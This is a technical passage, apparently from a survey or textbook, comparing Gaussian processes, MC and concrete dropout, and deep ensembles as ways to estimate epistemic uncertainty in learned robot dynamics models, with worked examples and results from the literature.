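Exact training requires factorising the *N* × *N* matrix, which takes about *N*³/6 operations, or about 1.3 billion for 2,000 transitions. Ten times as many transitions require a thousand times as many operations. Training repeats the factorisation for each new hyperparameter setting. Arcieri and colleagues kept only the latest 2,000 transitions for every model in their comparison, at the risk of losing important older ones. At ten actions per second, 2,000 transitions cover just over three minutes of experience.

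Prediction also takes a lot of computation. After training on *N* transitions, a mean takes about *N* operations and a variance about *N*²/2, so with 2,000 transitions each variance takes about a thousand times as many operations as a mean. These operations add up for a planner that makes 10,000 predictions before every action.

#### Jumps

The squared-exponential kernel assumes that the function is smooth (infinitely differentiable), and contacts break this assumption. Suppose a robot's finger has no effect on an object until they touch at *x* = 0, after which the same action moves the object by 1. The agent has one observation on each side, a change of 0 at *x* = −0.5 and a change of 1 at *x* = 0.5. With the hyperparameters from the worked example, the GP predicts a change of about 0.55 just before contact, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The true change is 0, nearly three standard deviations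 away.

With more data near the contact, training would shorten the length scale. But a stationary kernel has the same length scale everywhere, so the model would also become needlessly uncertain about smooth motion away from the contact. Arcieri and colleagues chose a Matérn kernel, which assumes less smoothness, though its functions are still continuous.

#### Wrong length scales

The variance can also be wrong for a smooth function. With a length scale of 3 instead of 1, the single observation at 0 would leave a variance of 0.11 at *x* = 1 instead of 0.64. If the true length scale is 1, the model is badly overconfident there, and the mistake cannot be detected from the variance alone.

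*Regression* shows how a wrong length scale also confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. Its example takes data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, fixes the length scale at a wrong value, and refits the other hyperparameters. With a length scale of 0.3, the noise estimate fell to 0.00005 because the model treated noise as variation in the function. With a length scale of 3, it rose to 0.89 because the model treated real variation as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the correct settings, but the difference may be smaller with only a handful of transitions.

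### Sparse GPs

A sparse GP replaces the full dataset with *m* inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs whose function values summarise the data. Training adjusts their positions and the distribution of their values to maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. This reduces the computation from order *N*³ to order *m*²*N*, a factor of about 8,000 with 44,484 transitions and 500 inducing points. PILCO switched to a sparse GP after 300 data points.

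A sparse GP only approximates the full GP. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, note that the approximation can match the full GP once there are as many inducing points as data points, but using that many removes the computational saving. A few inducing points can summarise a function that changes slowly over a small region, but a complicated function of many inputs needs far more.

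Approximate GPs can still predict well. *Regression* reports results for predicting the torque that produces a given motion of a robot arm, using 21 inputs. An approximate GP based on 4,096 of the 44,484 training examples had a normalised squared error of 0.011, compared with 0.075 for linear regression and 0.040 for an earlier nonlinear method.

GP approximations differ in how well they detect unfamiliar states. Inducing-point methods leave the kernel unchanged, so the variance still returns to the prior far from the data. Random Fourier features replace the GP with a linear model on a fixed number of random features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained such a model on data with a gap in the middle. Its uncertainty in the gap was suitably wide with 1,000 points, but with a million it was as narrow there as among the data, although the gap was still empty. Their inducing-point model stayed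 uncertain in the gap in both cases.

### Deep kernels

Distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity. A deep kernel passes each input through a neural network *g* and applies an ordinary kernel to the resulting features, so the covariance is *k*(*g*(*x*), *g*(*x*′)). The network can learn which differences matter, and the GP still provides a variance after a single network pass.

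The variance now depends on the distance between features, which may be small even when the inputs are very different. Suppose the network maps an unfamiliar state to a point 0.1 length scales from the feature of the single observation in the worked example. The posterior variance is then 0.02, even if the state is so far from the observed one that an ordinary kernel would have given 1.00. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse.

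They measured its effect on image classifiers trained on one set of photographs and then shown pictures of house numbers. The score was the probability that the model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. One deep-kernel method scored 0.498 despite classifying 93.6 per cent of familiar images correctly, and another scored 0.876. When the network had to roughly preserve distances between inputs, the scores rose to 0.959 and 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also had different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement, and the experiments did not test robot dynamics.

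Deep kernels are also less reliable to train, because every network weight becomes a hyperparameter. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) fitted a deep kernel model to 200 points from a curve. The fit was jagged, extrapolated wildly and overfitted more than the same network trained with squared error. They prove that, when the signal variance is learned, the data-fit term of the log marginal likelihood equals −*N*/2 at the optimum for any kernel. They argue that training therefore improves the marginal likelihood mainly through the complexity term, by making all the points highly correlated, including those that should not be.

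Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute this explanation. The best signal variance itself depends on how well the kernel fits the data. When they substitute it back into the objective, a term appears that still penalises a poor fit:

$$\frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac1N\, y^\top(\hat K+\hat\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}y\right),$$

where the hats mark quantities divided by the signal variance. If only the complexity term mattered, they add, ordinary GPs would learn enormous length scales and fit almost straight lines.

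The algebra supports Wilson and colleagues: the −*N*/2 result alone does not show that training neglects the fit. But it does not explain the bad fit on the 200 points, and a flexible network may be able to correlate the points without fitting them much worse. Both groups agree that a deep kernel can overfit and that the training procedure matters. Ober and colleagues found that training on small random batches helps and that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network can fix the problem. Wilson and colleagues also suggest training the network first and then freezing it.

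### Current uses in robotics and control

Recent work often uses a GP to correct a physics model rather than to learn the whole dynamics. The GP is trained on the difference between the observed next state and the physics model's prediction. Far from the data, the GP's mean returns to zero, so the combined prediction reverts to the physics model's, which is a much better default than assuming that the state does not change.

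Giacomuzzo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Controller based on Gaussian Processes for Robotic Manipulators*, present a controller for robot arms that adds a safety term whose size depends on the GP's variance. They prove that the arm eventually follows the desired path with high probability, and they tested the controller on a simulated arm with two joints. Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, present a controller that keeps a system within its constraints with high probability while the GP learns from data collected during operation. Their numerical example is a quadrotor moving in a plane near the ground, where the airflow is difficult to model. These guarantees depend on the GP's assumptions, so a badly chosen kernel can undermine them.

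*Tractable Stochastic Hybrid Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Processes for Repetitive Tasks* (2025) handles abrupt changes in the dynamics by fitting a separate GP to the physics model's error in each mode of a switching system, so that no GP smooths over the switch. The method requires training data for each mode in advance.

*Safe Learning Predictive Control for Ego-World Robotic Systems* (2026) concerns a robot that must move safely around another robot. The other robot's physics is roughly known and stays the same, but its control rule is unknown and may change, so the method builds on GP regression to refine its predictions from data observed online.

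Some researchers still use GPs to learn the full dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) adopts PILCO's model almost unchanged, with a zero prior mean, a squared-exponential kernel and state changes as targets. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) uses sparse GPs and deep kernels, alongside ensembles, to direct an agent towards transitions from which it should learn most about the environment.

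## Monte Carlo dropout and concrete dropout

A Gaussian process has an exact formula for its variance, but it becomes slow as transitions accumulate. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates epistemic uncertainty with a single ordinary neural network, which can train on far more data. It needs almost no new code, because many networks already use dropout to prevent overfitting. Researchers disagree about whether the variation that dropout creates counts as epistemic uncertainty.

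### From a training trick to an uncertainty estimate

During training, dropout sets each hidden unit's output to zero with probability *p*. A new random mask for every training example records which units stay. Most code divides the remaining outputs by 1 − *p* so that the expected input to the next layer does not change. Because any unit may be missing, the others cannot depend on it, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training data. After training, engineers normally switch dropout off and predict with the full network.

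Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. For a given state and action, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random mask, run the input through the network, and record the predicted mean and the learned variance.
2. Repeat with new masks until there are *T* passes.
3. Average the *T* means to get the prediction.
4. Use the variance of the *T* means as the epistemic part of the uncertainty and the average learned variance as the aleatoric part.

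This is the formula for total variance again, with *T* masks in place of *M* models. The original version used one constant noise level instead of a learned variance. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

With dropout, the agent trains only one network, but each prediction takes *T* passes through it. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) timed a planner on a single graphics card. An episode took 1.0 seconds with no uncertainty estimate, 1.4 seconds with an ensemble of three networks, and 4.2 seconds with 20 dropout passes. If a planner makes thousands of predictions per action, the extra prediction time can therefore outweigh the training time saved.

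### The variational argument

Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure with variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. The closest member is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here, the family consists of the distributions over weights that dropout can produce. Each column of a weight matrix *W* carries the output of one unit, and dropout multiplies it by a Bernoulli (two-outcome) variable that is 0 with probability *p* and 1/(1 − *p*) otherwise. Training can change *W*, but the noise keeps this two-outcome form.

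If *q* is a member of the family, minimising its KL divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\text{data}\mid\text{weights})\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \text{prior}\big).$$

The first term favours weights that fit the data under many different masks, and the second keeps *q* close to the prior. Averaging over all masks would take too long, so training draws one mask per transition, which gives the right gradient on average. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with variance *s*², the KL term comes down approximately to a weight penalty and an entropy term. With the Gaussian likelihood and a learned variance, the full loss is

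$$L_{\text{drop}} = \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\frac{(y_n-\mu_{z_n}(x_n))^2}{2\sigma_{z_n}^2(x_n)}+\tfrac12\log\sigma^2_{z_n}(x_n)\right]}_{\text{data fit}} + \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert W_l\rVert^2}{2s^2(1-p_l)}}_{\text{weight penalty}} - \underbrace{\frac1N\sum_l K_l\,H(p_l)}_{\text{entropy}} .$$

Here *z<sub>n</sub>* is the mask for transition *n*, *l* runs over the layers, *K<sub>l</sub>* is the number of units that feed layer *l*, and *H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). If the removal rates are fixed in advance, the entropy term is constant and can be left out. This leaves the likelihood loss with ordinary dropout and a penalty on large weights. Many engineers minimise this loss anyway, which is why Gal and Ghahramani could say that existing dropout networks already contain uncertainty estimates.

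*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) notes that the dropout loss is not strictly a variational objective. Dropout gives positive probability to weights of exactly zero, but a Gaussian prior gives that value none, so the KL divergence is infinite. Changing the prior or replacing the exact zeros with very narrow Gaussians can fix this. A more serious concern is that even the closest distribution in the dropout family may be far from the posterior.

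In early tests on ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani's method had a better likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten and an error at least as low on nine. But the test points came from random splits of the same datasets, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs in unfamiliar states.

### Osband's objection

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, that dropout's variation does not behave like a posterior. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer repeated the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). As Foong and colleagues summarise the argument, duplicating the data leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, and in a linear model the uncertainty does not fall as the dataset grows if the dropout rate and weight penalty are fixed.

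A model with a single weight *w* shows why. It predicts *wx*, and dropout either removes the input or divides it by 1 − *p*. The mean over many passes is *wx*, and the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var} = w^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With *w* = 2 and *p* = 0.1, a pass at *x* = 1 gives 2.22 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.44. At *x* = 3 the variance is 4.0. The formula doesn't include the number of observations or their locations, so ten transitions and ten thousand give the same uncertainty if they produce the same trained weight.

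Training does not shrink the weight enough to fix this. Averaged over masks, the squared error for one transition is

$$(y-wx)^2 + w^2x^2\,\frac{p}{1-p},$$

so dropout adds its own variance to the loss as a penalty. The best weight is 1 − *p* times the ordinary least-squares slope. If the data have a slope of 2.22, the weight settles at 2 and the variance at *x* = 1 settles at 0.44, however much data the agent collects. This calculation already leaves out the weight penalty, so reducing that penalty as the data grow would not help. It also shows a cost in accuracy, since the mean prediction is 10 per cent too small.

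A wider model has a smaller variance even when the agent has learned nothing more about the environment. If 100 units each carry a hundredth of the weight and dropout removes them independently, the variance at *x* = 1 falls from 0.44 to 0.0044.

Real networks are more flexible than this example suggests. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with removal rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and found that their uncertainties differed at first but were almost the same by the end of training, so the weights can evidently compensate for the rate to some extent. But both networks had the same data, so the test does not show that uncertainty falls as data accumulate.

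### Learning the removal rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) largely accept the objection. They point out that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can lower its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. An engineer could search for a better rate by hand, but in reinforcement learning the dataset grows after every episode, so the search would have to start again each time. Their paper, *Concrete Dropout*, instead learns the rate along with the weights.

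In the loss above, the data-fit term favours a low dropout rate because random masks disturb good predictions. The entropy term favours a rate of 0.5, where *H*(*p*) reaches its maximum of 0.69, compared with 0.33 at *p* = 0.1. The entropy term is divided by *N*, so it weakens as data accumulate. It is also multiplied by the number of units, so wider layers tend to keep higher rates.

Gradient descent cannot adjust the rate directly, because a unit is either on or off. Gal, Hron and Kendall therefore use a smooth approximation called the Concrete distribution. They draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1, compute

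$$\tilde z = \operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac1t\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

and multiply the unit's output by 1 − *z̃*, where sigmoid(*a*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*</sup>). Their code sets the temperature *t* to 0.1. If *p* = 0.1, a draw of *u* = 0.5 gives a *z̃* of almost exactly 0, so the unit stays. A draw of 0.95 gives 0.999, which removes it, and a draw of 0.9 gives 0.5, which halves its output. A small increase in *p* lowers the threshold a little, so the loss changes smoothly and has a useful gradient.

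"Concrete Dropout" describes a test of the method on noisy points from a straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell, the estimated noise approached its true value, and the dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The method's main advantage over hand-tuned dropout is that nobody has to tune the rate. On nine standard regression datasets, its likelihoods were about as good as those of hand-tuned dropout, though only after a final step that refitted the noise level.

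### What a learned rate does not fix

Concrete dropout answers the literal objection, because its variance can shrink as data accumulate. It may not shrink at the right speed, though. The one-weight model is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose every observation is at *x* = 1, the average outcome is 2, the noise variance is 1 and the weight penalty is negligible. The rate that minimises the loss is then

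$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2N}} .$$

After one observation, the dropout rate is 0.12 and the variance at *x* = 1 is 0.42. After five, the variance is 0.00018. The exact posterior variance with an equally weak prior is 1/*N*, which is 1 after one observation and 0.2 after five, so concrete dropout's variance after five observations is about 1,100 times too small. In a wide network, the rates are still 0.2 to 0.4 after 10,000 points, so how fast the rate falls depends heavily on the architecture.

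Learning the rate also doesn't change the shape of the variance. In the one-weight model, the variance at *x* = 3 is nine times that at *x* = 1 for any *p*. This ratio is correct for a straight line through the origin, because the exact posterior variance also grows with *x*². The shape is wrong when the model has an intercept, which dropout normally isn't applied to. Suppose a robot has tried many actions near *x* = 3 and none near 0. An exact posterior with a weak prior would be most certain near 3. But dropout's variance is still *w*²*x*²*p*/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *x* = 0, where the robot has no data.

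Engineers usually shift the inputs so that their average is zero, which fixes the problem in this example. The variance then rises with distance from the centre of the data. But if the data form two clusters, the centre may lie in the empty space between them, and the variance will be lowest there.

The uncertainty estimate also depends on the activation function, which determines how each unit responds to its input. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and tested their predictions beyond the end of the training period. Uncertainty increased with distance from the data when the networks used ReLU units, whose output keeps growing as their input grows, but stayed bounded when they used tanh units, whose output levels off.

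### Too little uncertainty between clusters

Foong and colleagues prove that the problem with gaps is built into small dropout networks. They consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units but not on the inputs. Let *a<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) be the input to hidden unit *i* and *w<sub>i</sub>* its randomly masked output weight. The masks are independent, so the variances add up:

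$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2 .$$

Each term is convex, because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. The variance is the sum of these terms, so it is also convex. Anywhere on the straight line between two inputs, it therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

In the earlier worked example, with observations at −2 and 2, the Gaussian process has a variance of about 0.01 at each observation and 0.96 halfway between them. A one-layer dropout network that matches the 0.01 at both observations can have a variance of at most 0.01 anywhere between them. This limit holds for every distribution in the dropout family, so a better optimiser, a better prior or a learned dropout rate would not raise it.

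An exact posterior avoids this because its weights are correlated. Two weights can both be uncertain while their changes cancel at the observations but not in the gap. Dropout removes units independently, so it cannot reproduce that cancellation. Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, compared methods for single-layer networks in one dimension, using Gaussian processes and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the posterior, as references. They found that MC dropout captured uncertainty between data points poorly, and they gave the same explanation. Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks*, had found something similar with six data points.

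Most dynamics models have at least two hidden layers, and the theorem does not cover them. Foong and colleagues in fact prove that a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions, at any removal rate strictly between 0 and 1. (This fails if dropout also removes inputs, which may be why concrete dropout reduced the input rate to almost zero on the standard regression datasets.)

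In practice, training did not find these solutions. Foong and colleagues measured the uncertainty at 300 points along a line through two clusters and compared it with exact inference in an infinitely wide network. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers did not help. When they started some networks from weights that already gave high uncertainty between the clusters, further training removed it, so the problem comes at least partly from the training objective.

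They then tested whether the uncertainty helped choose data. They started each model with five points from a 14-dimensional dataset on ship propulsion, then added the point with the highest variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the error on held-out data, averaged over 20 runs, after this process and after adding points at random. A model that always predicts the mean would have an error near 1.

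| Model | Highest variance | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process (one-layer limit) | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| MC dropout, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| MC dropout, two hidden layers | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| MC dropout, three hidden layers | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| MC dropout, four hidden layers | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The one-layer dropout model did much worse when it chose points by its own uncertainty than when points were chosen at random. It kept choosing from clusters it had already sampled heavily because its uncertainty there did not fall, as Osband's objection predicts. Deeper networks had this problem less severely but did little better than random choice. The researchers had already seen approximate methods fail on this dataset, so it is not a typical case. Still, an agent that explores by seeking uncertain transitions relies on the same kind of ranking by uncertainty.

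### Dropout in PILCO and later dynamics models

Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen (2016), in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a dropout network that had two hidden layers of 200 units. PILCO passes a distribution over states through its model using formulas that do not work for neural networks. Their version, Deep PILCO, instead represents the distribution with sampled states, called particles. Each particle has its own dropout mask, which stays fixed along the rollout. At every step, the algorithm fits a Gaussian to the predicted states and draws new particles from it.

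On a simulated version of PILCO's cart-and-pendulum task, Deep PILCO needed slightly more trials than PILCO to learn the task, but it matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and then improved on it, reaching 0.3 against PILCO's 0.4. These are averages over four runs. Forty rounds took Deep PILCO 5.85 hours and PILCO 20.7 hours, although Deep PILCO ran on a graphics card and PILCO on an ordinary processor. Deep PILCO's more lasting advantage is that its running time does not grow with the number of trials.

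Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen tried dropout rates of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.05 worked best. With no dropout, the model had not learned sensible dynamics even after 75 trials. A rate of 0.2 also failed, presumably because the network underfitted. They interpret the failure at zero as evidence that the model must represent uncertainty. But setting the rate to zero also removes dropout's protection against overfitting, so this is weaker evidence than the earlier PILCO experiment that discarded the variance and kept the same mean predictions.

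Deep PILCO also avoided much of Osband's objection by keeping only the last ten trials, or 250 transitions. The amount of data stopped growing once that limit was reached, so a fixed dropout rate did less harm than it would with a growing dataset. When Gal, Hron and Kendall repeated the experiment with concrete dropout, the dropout rates and epistemic uncertainty fell as episodes accumulated, and the agent earned about the same reward. They measured that uncertainty on held-out transitions from the agent's own experience, which does not show how the model behaves in unfamiliar states. Arcieri and colleagues later chose concrete dropout over the fixed-rate version because the rate must adapt as data grow, and it earned higher returns in their comparison.

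Buckman, Hafner and colleagues had less success with dropout in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion* (2018). They needed several varied predictions to decide how far to trust a rollout, and thought that dropout or Bayesian networks might supply better variety than an ensemble. They found that both made the underlying models less accurate, and used an ensemble instead, which they describe as far easier to train. They give no figures for the loss of accuracy, but it is consistent with the shrunken weight in the one-weight model and with Deep PILCO's failure at a dropout rate of 0.2.

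Recent work still uses dropout for models of physical systems outside reinforcement learning. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) applies it to a recurrent network that predicts how a system evolves. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) puts 25 concrete dropout layers into a network that approximates a slow crash simulation, and compares that network with an ensemble. Its stated reason for learning the dropout rates is the usual one, that the variance collapses if a rate is too low and accuracy suffers if it is too high.

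Research on world models now treats dropout more often as an alternative than as the default method. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) mentions dropout as a way to avoid training several networks, while the survey by Zidan and colleagues presents ensembles as the practical remedy for epistemic uncertainty.

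## Ensembles of separately trained networks

Dropout gets varied predictions by switching off parts of one network. An ensemble gets them from several complete networks, usually with the same architecture, which train separately. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw different random starting weights for each of *M* networks.
2. Give each network the stored transitions, either the full set in its own random order or its own random resample.
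3. Train each network without reference to the others.
4. For a new state and action, run all *M* networks. The average of their means is the prediction, and the variance of their means is the disagreement.

When new transitions arrive, the agent retrains every network, often starting from that network's current weights. An ensemble of *M* networks needs *M* times as much memory as a single network and *M* times as much computation for training and prediction, though the networks can run in parallel.

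### Deterministic and probabilistic ensembles

A deterministic ensemble trains its members with squared error, so each gives a single predicted change. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018) uses one, with different starting weights and a different random subset of the data for each member. Disagreement between members is the only measure of uncertainty in such an ensemble. After 10,000 steps on loose gravel, all the members will predict roughly the average step and barely disagree, so a planner will treat the next step as nearly certain even though the foot sometimes slips.

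A probabilistic ensemble trains its members with the Gaussian likelihood, so each outputs a mean μ<sub>*i*</sub> and a learned variance σ<sub>*i*</sub>². The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the *M* Gaussians:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathcal N\big(y;\ \mu_i(x),\ \sigma_i^2(x)\big).$$

The mixture of the members' predictions can represent both noise and epistemic uncertainty, and it can have several peaks. If three members predict that a robot will stay upright and two predict that it will fall, a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the mixture would be centred on a half-fallen pose that no member predicts. But each member's learned variance is still arbitrary in unfamiliar states, and averaging these variances does not make them reliable.

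Probabilistic ensembles remain a standard choice. In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) call them particularly successful and describe a unicycle robot that used one to learn to race. After 11 minutes of real experience, the robot substantially outperformed a conventional model predictive controller. The method also limited how far the agent could rely on the model, so the result isn't due to the ensemble alone.

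### Where disagreement comes from

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a joint's movement as *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are the commands to two motors. The second motor was off in every stored transition. The gradient for *w*<sub>2</sub> contains the factor *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is always zero, so training never changes that weight. If the data are noiseless, all the members learn the same *w*<sub>1</sub>, but each keeps its random starting value of *w*<sub>2</sub>. Their predictions therefore differ only when the second motor is on, as they should, because the data contain no examples of that case.

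The size of the disagreement depends on the variance of the starting weights, though. If that variance is α², the disagreement at *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 is also α². The exact posterior variance there equals the prior variance of *w*<sub>2</sub>, τ², because the data contain no information about the second motor. With a starting standard deviation of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, the disagreement is 100 times too small.

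*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves the general result that, for linear models with more weights than data points, disagreement is (α/τ)² times the exact posterior variance. In a test with 60 weights, 20 data points and 256 members, the formula predicted the disagreement with a median error of 1.9 per cent. Engineers normally choose α to make training run smoothly, so its value is a poor guide to how uncertain anyone should be about a motor.

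Pearce and colleagues point out that a ReLU unit may output zero on all the training data. Its outgoing weight then doesn't affect the fit, but it can affect predictions on other inputs.

However, no term in the loss encourages the members to differ. They share an architecture, an optimiser and most or all of their data, so they may extrapolate in the same way. For example, if the hidden units are tanh, every member's prediction levels off far from the data, whether or not the true dynamics do.

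### Random starting weights or bootstrap resamples

Different starting weights do not capture uncertainty that comes from noise in the data. In the one-weight model from the discussion of dropout, all *N* observations are at *x* = 1, the noise variance is 1, and the exact posterior variance with a weak prior is 1/*N*. Squared error has only one minimum here, so every member that trains on the full dataset reaches the same weight, and the disagreement is zero even after a single noisy observation.

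The bootstrap addresses this problem by training each member on *N* transitions drawn at random, with replacement, from the *N* stored ones, so some appear several times and others not at all. In the one-weight model, the expected disagreement in a large ensemble becomes (*N* − 1)/*N*². This is 0.16 for five observations, close to the exact 0.2, but still zero for one observation, because every resample is the same. The bootstrap also adds no disagreement about the unused motor, because no resample contains a transition with that motor on.

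Resampling leaves each member with only about 63 per cent of the distinct transitions to train on. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which made the method popular, trained every network on the full dataset because deep networks usually do better with more data. Random starting weights and shuffling were enough for good performance. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) also found no improvement from resampling. Chua and colleagues nevertheless used the bootstrap for their dynamics models.

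Studies differ on whether randomness in the data or in training causes more of the variation between networks. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) measured both on protein-structure data and found that noise in the targets caused most of the variance when there were fewer than 5,000 data points. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that randomness in training has a larger effect than the random sampling of data.

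The case for the bootstrap is strongest early in learning on a noisy real robot, when the agent has few transitions. The bootstrap adds less in a deterministic simulator because the targets contain no noise.

### How many members

Disagreement is an estimate from a small sample, so it is noisy itself. Suppose the members' predictions are independent draws from a Gaussian with variance *v*, and let *s*² be their sample variance (with divisor *M* − 1). Then (*M* − 1)*s*²/*v* follows a chi-squared distribution with mean *M* − 1 and variance 2(*M* − 1). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative standard error:

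$$\frac{\operatorname{sd}(s^2)}{v} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M-1}} .$$

The last column of the table gives the chance of ranking two states in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other, assuming independent estimates.

| Members | Relative standard error | Middle 90% of estimates, as a multiple of the true variance | Chance of wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 0.18 to 2.4 | 26% |
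| 10 | 47% | 0.37 to 1.9 | 16% |
| 20 | 32% | 0.53 to 1.6 | 7% |

Reducing the standard error to 10 per cent would take 201 members. With five members, the estimate is also 20 per cent too low on average, because the formula for total variance divides by *M* instead of *M* − 1. Averaging over several state variables reduces the noise, but by less than if the variables were independent, because the same networks predict all of them.

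Most researchers use far fewer than 20 members. Chua and colleagues found five sufficient, and Pearce and colleagues used five to ten. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) tested several ensemble sizes in control tasks and found only marginal gains in reward beyond five. A planner can benefit from the averaged prediction alone, so this result doesn't show that five members are enough to measure disagreement well.

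Five members may still be enough to detect a very unfamiliar state. If the true variance differed 85-fold between the familiar and unfamiliar states, as it might in the first worked example of disagreement, five members would rank the two wrongly only about once in 2,500 cases. They are much less useful for choosing between two moderately uncertain plans.

### When the members agree too much

Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise, but it cannot correct a spread that is too small. The spread is often too small because engineers penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. In the two-motor example, only the penalty affects *w*<sub>2</sub>, so it pulls that weight to zero in every member. All the members then agree that the unused motor does nothing.

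Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, report a collapse of this kind. They trained ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks on a few observations of a one-dimensional transition function. Each network had two layers of 50 tanh units and its own random starting weights. They also drew the same numbers of networks with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples approximately from the posterior. The sampled networks differed from one another where there were no data, but the ensemble members all gave nearly the same curve, even with 20 of them.

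The researchers judged this from plots and gave no numerical measure of diversity. They also trained every member under the same zero-mean prior on the weights, which amounts to a shared weight penalty. The experiment therefore shows that adding members does not prevent collapse, but it does not show whether ensembles without the penalty would also have collapsed.

Pearce and colleagues compared ensembles with and without regularisation on a toy regression problem. Pulling every network's weights towards zero made the networks too similar. Without this pull, the networks were diverse, but they overfitted the data and had no connection to a prior. Pearce and colleagues proposed anchoring, which pulls each network's weights towards their own random draw from the prior.

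#### Larger networks

Members can also become more alike as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. Accuracy stayed about the same, but members disagreed less as width increased, both on digits and on unfamiliar images of clothing.

Kirsch suggests that wide networks disagree less because each one already acts like an average of many smaller networks. If single networks' predictions have variance *v*, independent averages of 16 networks have variance *v*/16, so the averages disagree much less. Another explanation, from *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021), is that larger networks are less sensitive to their starting weights because they are less likely to get stuck in different local minima.

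Smaller disagreement does not always mean worse detection. In Kirsch's test, the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling clothing from digits, so the ranking of images by disagreement was preserved even though the values were smaller. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath had found that detection became significantly worse with a different set of images. Either way, a robot that stops at a fixed level of disagreement would need a new threshold whenever its engineers widened the networks.

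The problem also occurs outside image classifiers. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested networks that work on data arranged as linked nodes. Separately initialised members converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

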